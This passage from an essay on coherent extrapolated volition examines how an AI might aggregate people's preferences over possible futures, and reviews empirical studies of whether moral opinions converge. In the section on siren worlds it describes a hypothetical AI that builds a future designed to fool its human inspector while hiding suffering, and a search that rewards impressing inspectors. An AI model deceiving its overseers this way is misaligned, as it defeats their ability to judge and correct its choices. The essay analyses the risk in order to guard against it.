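Most of the people affected by the choice of a future have not been born. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a question of *standing*, or whose views count. He gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. The passengers want to arrive quickly, but everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. He cites a 13 per cent difference in energy use per mile between ways of programming such cars. A car trained only on its passengers' preferences will tend to neglect the interests of people outside it. Likewise, an AI guided only by the views of people alive now may neglect future people, who could be far more numerous because Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years.

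His evidence is that real people tend to care less about future generations than about the present. Idealised people might care more, though nobody knows how much more.

Counting future people directly causes another problem, because different futures contain different people. Suppose P would have ten billion inhabitants and R a trillion, and each would prefer the future in which they exist. If they all voted, R would win by a hundred to one because it is larger. Averaging within each future removes the advantage of size, but it rewards the AI for creating people who are easy to please, as Hibbard saw.

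A creature built to prevent agreement, like the one in *CEV-tropes*, could block any decision that required unanimity. If the system instead added up everyone's ratings, one such creature would have little effect among billions of people, but its makers could produce billions of copies. The commenter who imagined the creature also suggested there might be a solution that suits humans and every mind they might create. That is hard to imagine, because somebody could design a mind to reject any given solution.

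Counting only people who are alive when the system starts would stop anyone from adding voters afterwards, but it would give people a reason to create minds before then. The designers would need a rule for which of those minds to count, and Baum thinks a sufficiently advanced AI arguably should count.

### Futures that deceive the inspector

A long list may contain futures that look much better than they are. Armstrong calls one kind a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering. He first imagines an evil AI that has to show an inspector possible futures and may build only one that the inspector approves. It might design a world that seems strange at first but gradually becomes more appealing as the inspector explores it and finds what look like answers to each doubt. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so there is plenty of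 room to hide things.

Armstrong then removes the evil AI. If such a world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it even if nobody designed it. The search will also find *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but have whatever features make the best impression on the inspector. Their inhabitants might constantly announce how happy they are. People in a really good world would spend their time on better things, so their world might score lower.

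An invented example shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose one possible world in a thousand is good and scores between 80 and 90 on inspection, one in a billion is a siren world that scores 99, and the rest score below 80. A trillion worlds will include about a billion good ones and a thousand siren worlds. An AI that picks the highest score will pick a siren world. If it instead picks at random from those scoring at least 80, the chance of a siren world is about one in a million.

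Armstrong favours this kind of random choice among acceptable worlds, or a much smaller search. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions that humanity really faces would give 2²⁵ (about 34 million) futures. He adds that none of these decisions may involve switching on an AI that itself tries to impress the inspector. A random choice can still miss anything the test for acceptability leaves out. If the inspectors check for health and wealth but forget freedom, accepting a lower score for health and wealth doesn't make freedom more likely.

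Idealised agents should be harder to fool than ordinary people, but the search may be correspondingly more powerful. Inspecting a future is also an experience, so it becomes part of the agent's path. An agent who spends a simulated year exploring a siren world may come out with values that suit that world, and would then honestly report its changed preferences. Arbital also warns that designers could be exposed to material that hacks their minds merely by looking at the futures inside a CEV calculation.

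### A future that nobody wants

The list can also change the result when every agent judges every future correctly. Suppose the designers add T, a future of endless torment. Ana and Chen think T is nine times as far below extinction as their favourite future is above it, so on their old scales T would get −900. Ben thinks that T and extinction are equally bad. Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 100 again gives:

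| | P: Earth preserved | Q: many communities | R: one remade civilisation | S: extinction | T: torment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 97 | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen | 100 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 210 | 258 | 285 | 180 | 0 |

Before the designers added T, P won with 210 and R came third with 150. Now R wins, although nobody wants T and nobody has changed their mind about the other four futures.

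Ana's scale now has to extend down to T, which squeezes her other ratings together. She used to rate P 80 points above R, and now the gap is 8. Chen's gap has shrunk from 70 to 7. Ben's scale hasn't changed, so he still rates R 90 points above P. Together, Ana and Chen used to outweigh him by 150 to 90, and now he outweighs them by 90 to 15. They have lost most of their influence over the choice between good futures because they care so much about avoiding a terrible one. Armstrong's commenters found the same effect in the example where Bob lost his cookie because he hated whippings.

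The other scales in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* don't prevent this if every future counts equally. On each of them, adding T changes the winner from P to R. Giving T less weight can help. Suppose the system equalises variance, and T has a weight of 1 per cent while the four original futures share the rest. R still wins, but P wins if T's weight is 0.1 per cent. The designers would therefore need to know quite accurately how much weight to give a future that everyone hopes to avoid. Scaling by best and worst ignores the weights, so T would have its full effect even with a weight of one in a trillion.

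In this example, adding T doesn't change the results of criteria that use only the order of preferences. All three agents still prefer P, Q and R to extinction, P still beats every other future in a majority vote, and there is still no shared first choice. But P still wins the majority vote only because nobody likes T much. Adding a future that some people did like could produce a new winner or a circle. Adding T does change the result of requiring everyone to give a future at least 50, since R now passes along with Q.

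Nash's bargaining solution multiplies everyone's gains over a baseline, so the outcome depends on which baseline is used. If the baseline is extinction whether or not T is included, dividing Ana's gains by ten divides every product by ten, so Q still wins. If the baseline is each person's worst future, T replaces extinction as the baseline for Ana and Chen. The products are then about 605,000 for Q and 856,000 for R, so R wins.

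Armstrong proposes discarding every future that the AI could improve for someone without harming anyone else. This would remove both T and S, and P would win again. But T would stay if even one fanatic wanted it above everything else, because any change from T would make him worse off.

### Letting the agents choose the list

Even if the extrapolated people chose which futures to consider, somebody would have to design the procedure for comparing their lists. Baum makes a similar point about deciding whose views count and how to combine them. A group can reconsider these questions, but how it does so depends on how it was set up. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers can't just "let the AI figure it out".

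The example of Ana, Ben and Chen shows that the selected future can depend on the starting list. Suppose the system adds their ratings and asks them whether T should be on the list. They judge each list by the future the system would select from it, which is P without T and R with T. If the system starts without T, P totals 210 and R totals 150, so they leave T off. If it starts with T, R totals 285 and P totals 210, so they keep T. Both lists are stable, so asking again will never move the system from one to the other.

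Yudkowsky raised a similar possibility for the procedure as a whole. He thought that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. He was willing to accept any end point that made a good place to live, but Ben, who rates P at 10, might not be.

### Results that hold on many lists

The designers could instead run the comparison on many lists and act only on results that appear on all of them. In the example, neither P nor R wins on both lists, so the AI would build neither on this evidence. Q gets at least 50 from everyone with or without T, and all three agents always prefer P, Q and R to extinction.

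Even Q's success depends on which lists the designers test. If they add a future that Ben likes ten times as much as R, his rating of Q falls from 65 to 6.5. By adding extreme enough futures, they could shrink everyone's ratings except one person's, so that this person decided the total. They could do this for any agent, so one future would beat another on every possible list only if nobody preferred the other. Requiring the same result on every list brings the system back very close to the unanimous ranking, which rules out disasters but leaves most other questions open.

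Testing a limited range of lists is more useful, if the designers fix the range in advance and require the result to hold on every list. Trying lists until one produced agreement would be as misleading as doing the same with a dozen definitions of extrapolation. The range could include short and long lists, coarse and fine descriptions, and several weights for extreme futures. A result that held across all of these would be less likely to depend on how a particular list was drawn up, though the designers could still have left out a future that would have changed it.

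### Agreeing on rules instead

People might find it easier to agree on a few general rules than on a whole future. Yudkowsky suggested that CEV should choose "a small set of universal background rules" and leave the details of individual lives alone. These rules would work like laws of nature. His example of a current rule was that people age, grow weak and die, which he would like to replace with its opposite. He thought there should be few enough rules for people to learn them all, and that their effects should be predictable. Like his rules about coherence, this suggestion was part of his Nice Place to Live, not the initial dynamic.

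This would require far fewer judgments. Judging 25 possible rules one at a time takes 25 questions, while judging every combination of them means looking at 34 million futures. A siren world would also be easier to detect, since a short rule is easier to inspect than a universe.

But a rule's appeal depends on what it leads to. Ana might support a rule that every community governs itself if she expects most of Earth to stay recognisable, and oppose it if she expects Ben's friends to rebuild everything around her. To judge the rule, she needs to know which futures could follow and how likely each is, so the problem of weights comes back. Rules can also have bad results in combination. People might approve a rule that nobody ages and another that everyone may have as many children as they like, and then find that the growing population fills the available space.

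Rules against particular harms have less of this problem. Ana, Ben and Chen can agree that nobody may cause human extinction without settling how likely P, Q and R are, because each prefers all three to extinction. But they would need the list again to decide how much freedom to give up, or how much surveillance to accept, to enforce the rule.

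## What studies of real people show about convergence

No study has extrapolated anyone as fully as CEV requires. Researchers can't give a person every relevant fact or a thousand years to think, but they can ask her the same question twice, have her read an essay, or have her discuss the question with strangers for a weekend, and then record whether her answer changes. Each of these tests only a small step of extrapolation, and the results may be a poor guide to where a longer process would lead. Under the splitting rule, for example, Ann's view can change very little in the early rounds and still end at an extreme.

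### Asking the same question twice

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their moral judgements when nobody gives them a reason to. Each of the 404 participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In every session, they compared 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them hard to recognise.

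On average, participants gave something other than their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone who answered a pair six to ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer about 34 to 38 per cent of the time. Participants' answers were therefore far from random even for the hard pairs, but a single answer to a hard pair did not reliably predict what the person would say the next week.

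The researchers also used each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. Estimates from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). The 196 people with the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or getting tired and simplifying the task. Another 153 people were unsteady in both their answers and their weights. Models trained on one person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the 147 people who were steady in both.

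Instability rose with the difficulty of the choice and with the number of features a person used, so it was more than random noise. But Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether any particular person had reconsidered or just lost concentration, because choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. They conclude that researchers need to ask people for those reasons too.

These results give some support to the view that preferences need not settle. Someone who expects convergence within a person can reply that the participants received no new facts or arguments, so the experiment mostly measured carelessness that extrapolation would remove. This reply is weaker for the hard pairs, which, like candidate futures such as P and R, differ in many ways at once. A person who has to weigh many conflicting features may have no settled answer for extrapolation to recover. The experiment also didn't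 test Marcello's objection, which concerns the order in which people hear arguments.

### Giving people information

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall made a prediction that resembles a small extrapolation. He wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were fully informed. He made an exception for people who supported it purely as retribution, because he didn't expect facts to change their minds.

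Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested how information about the death penalty affects support for it, in a one-hour experiment with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Some read an essay arguing that executions do not deter crime. Others read about discrimination, botched executions and the strain of years on death row, or about all of these topics, and a control group read about something else. According to Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, support fell substantially among those who read about the death penalty, but the information did not lead a majority to oppose it. People who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their views.

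Later researchers gave participants, mostly students, much more information. Clarke and colleagues review the tests by Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), and Wright, Bohm and Jamieson (1995). *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022) reports a more recent test.

| Study | Participants | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
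| Vidmar and Sarat | 181 residents of Amherst | A short essay | Support fell, but no majority against |
| Vidmar and Dittenhoffer | 39 Canadian students | A long essay, library reading and discussion | Support fell from about half to 24 per cent, and 71 per cent were opposed |
| Bohm, Clark and Aveni | 272 Alabama students, 190 of them in the course | A 40-hour course | Support fell modestly, and a majority still supported the penalty |
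| Wright, Bohm and Jamieson | 106 students, 38 of them in the course | A course | Support fell slightly |
| Harmon and colleagues | 122 students, with no control group | A semester-long course | Opposition rose from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55 |

Only the smallest study produced a majority against the death penalty. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, which compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class, found no evidence that knowledge reduces support. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) therefore claims too much when it calls Marshall's hypothesis "confirmed" and cites only the 1976 experiment. Information usually reduced support a little, but supporters who cared most about retribution kept their view.

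This is what Hubin would expect. A fact about deterrence can change the mind of someone who supports executions because they deter murder, but not the mind of someone who thinks murderers deserve to die. Argument has not brought the two sides together on capital punishment, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Smith's appeal to past moral agreement.

Someone who expects convergence can answer that no course makes anyone fully informed, and that the case for retribution also depends on facts. Clarke and colleagues point out that people who want the guilty punished should care whether courts convict the innocent. When they wrote, the United States had freed about one innocent prisoner from death row for every seven it had executed. In their small pilot study, people who read about this problem became less supportive of the death penalty, whatever their initial level of support.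 Yet Harmon and colleagues found no significant link between knowing about innocence cases and opposing it.

People also respond to information in ways that have little to do with its content. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixed evidence on deterrence to 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. Both groups said it made them more confident in their original view. The selection of facts may matter too, since two teachers could each present only true facts and still move their students in different directions. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (2010), Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery say that earlier tests assumed there is one objective set of facts about the death penalty, and they designed their own study without that assumption.

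Even real changes may not last. Bohm and Vogel found that, some years after a course, former students' opinions had drifted back towards where they started. Marla Sandys found no rebound among 23 students after about a year. A defender of extrapolation could say that Bohm and Vogel's students forgot what they had learned, which an idealised agent would not do, while a critic could say that they had adopted the views of their class and dropped them when they left.

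### Estimating informed opinion with statistics

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that, instead of teaching people, researchers could use statistics to estimate what the public would believe without ignorance, confusion, strong emotion or bias. They argue that this would not impose an outside standard, because people already criticise one another's moral judgements for these faults.

For ignorance, the simplest version would ask many people both what they know and what they think, and fit an equation such as

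opposition = a + b · knowledge + c · age + d · income.

The researcher would then set everyone's knowledge to the maximum and calculate the predicted opinion. But b comes from comparing different people, and those who know a lot about the death penalty may have studied it because they already opposed it. In that case, teaching the others would have less effect than the equation predicts.

The figures from Harmon and colleagues allow a rough check. At the end of the course, each additional correct answer on an 18-question test was associated with about 1.2 more points of opposition to the death penalty, after adjusting for other differences between the students. The average student had gained 2.7 correct answers, which predicts a rise of about 3.2 points, but opposition rose by only 2.2. The same equation predicts a score of about 40 for a class that answered every question correctly, well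 above the scale's midpoint of 33, which would imply that informed students oppose the death penalty. The average student actually ended slightly below the midpoint, and still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

### Letting people talk

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The group does not have to reach a verdict. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, examined four such polls, in which 2,460 Americans considered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread, fell by 0.13.

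These movements are small, but they favour convergence between people. A sceptic would attribute them to conformity, since people may moderate their views just from spending hours being polite to strangers. All the participants also lived in the same country and read the same briefings, so the polls can't show whether people from very different cultures would converge.

Hewitt and colleagues then had 4,088 other Americans talk with one of six AI chatbots, either about the same proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. They tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, but they did not bring people's views closer together. The partisan gap changed by only 0.03 points, and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, which was not significantly different from the control group. This may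 mean that people converge because they meet one another, whether by conforming or by hearing opponents' reasons directly. But ten minutes with a chatbot also gives people much less time and information than a deliberative poll does.

Discussion can also lead people to arrange their options along the same line, even if they still disagree about which is best. Futures P, Q and R fit on a line from preserving Earth to remaking it, with Q in the middle, because none of Ana, Ben and Chen ranks Q last. Each of them likes a future less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and majority voting on them can't go in circles. No such line exists in the earlier example of three equal groups with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, because every option comes last for somebody.

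In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used rankings from several deliberative polls to measure the largest share of participants whose preferences fitted on a single line. That share tended to grow after deliberation, especially on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have learned most. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

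This result fits the view that partial agreement is enough, because a shared ordering of the options makes a stable majority winner more likely even while people still want different things. A critic can reply that the ordering may have come from the briefing materials. If they present energy policy as a choice between cheap and clean power, readers may arrange the options that way, whereas other materials might have led them to think about national independence. The shared ordering would then depend on which materials people read.

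The spread of opinion in a group can also stay the same while individuals change their views a lot. Suppose three people rate a proposal at 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion and at 8, 5 and 2 afterwards. The average and the spread are unchanged, but the first and third people have swapped ratings. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies this kind of mixing with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two orderings. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and −1 if the order reverses, as it does here. *Beyond Polarization* argues that many mathematical models of opinion change fail to explain mixing. If mixing is common, it supports Yudkowsky's point that a population can be more predictable than its members.

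### An AI mediator

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a language model to look for agreement within groups. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question of public policy. The model drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one through a simulated vote. Members then criticised the chosen statement and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average.

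This may suggest that people agree more than they realise, but the system was searching for wording that people would endorse, and vague wording often gets more support. Two people can sign a statement in favour of "fair taxes" and still want different rates. Wording alone doesn't explain why members' own positions also moved closer together. Members might have learned something from the statement, or adjusted to what they took to be the group's opinion.

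Both the mediator and the deliberative polls bring people together before measuring agreement. Their results are therefore more relevant to a system that extrapolates people jointly, as Yudkowsky wanted, than to one that extrapolates them separately.

### How well models reproduce individuals

A system that simulated idealised people would first need accurate models of actual people. Researchers now build "digital twins", language models given information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built them for about a thousand Americans from long interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 86 per cent as often as the people themselves did when asked again later.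 If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers, a twin at this level would match about 69 per cent of her answers.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports lower scores on the same measure for other tasks: 0.80 for a personality test and 0.66 for economic games, in which people make choices about money. It also reports 0.74 on the General Social Survey for models given only demographic details, such as age and sex. This means much of the accuracy did not depend on more personal information.

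Other results are less favourable. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that twins built from a data set with more than 500 answers per person were right 71.7 per cent of the time, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), detailed twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The detailed answers therefore added almost nothing to demographics, and improved only modestly on models that knew nothing about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Most models stayed close to an average person's scores, which keeps the average error low without capturing any particular person.

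A simulation that replaces individuals with typical members of their group will find too much agreement. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured this effect using simulated Korean citizens of specified sex, age, education and region. When a question asked for two choices from a list, two simulated people with the same details picked the same pair 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people with the same details.

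### Simulated reflection

Jang and colleagues also tested whether language models can simulate people changing their minds. They had six models play 640 invented citizens and answer eight policy questions from national surveys. The main model's answers differed from those of the matching real groups by 29 percentage points on average. When real groups disagreed, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

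The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six for three rounds, giving reasons, replying to one another, and changing sides 35 to 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the exercise with each citizen seeing only its own earlier remarks, the groups ended in nearly the same place for five of the six models, even though the original debates had looked a lot like deliberation. A one-line reminder of each citizen's starting position sharply reduced how often the citizens changed sides.

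On six of the seven questions used in the debates, the groups also ended close together whether their members all started on one side, all started on the other, or were evenly split. People would behave this way under the settling rule, but here the stable end point probably came from the language model, which played every citizen. On five of the seven questions, the real population's opinion lay outside the range in which the groups ended. A simulation of idealised agents could pass a test for path dependence in the same way without being evidence about the people it was supposed to represent.

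A harder test used simulated citizens built from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. This failure isn't evidence for or against convergence, because it shows only that the models were inaccurate.

Better models may reproduce people's present answers much more accurately, but this would not show that they could predict idealised ones. Suppose a model correctly estimates that Ann gives tradition a weight of exactly 0.6. After any amount of reflection, that weight will still be 0.6 if she follows the settling rule, but it will end close to 1 if she follows the splitting rule. Both predictions fit everything she says today, so the designers could not work out which is right by testing the model on her present views.

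To show that a model can extrapolate people's views, researchers would have to test its predictions of how those views change. The model could predict how each member of a new deliberative poll will answer at the end, and researchers could seal the predictions until the poll was over. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the model can extrapolate people's views through a few days of discussion. Researchers could repeat the test with people who had studied for a year or moved to another country, but they couldn't check predictions about a person who had thought for a thousand years, because no such person exists.
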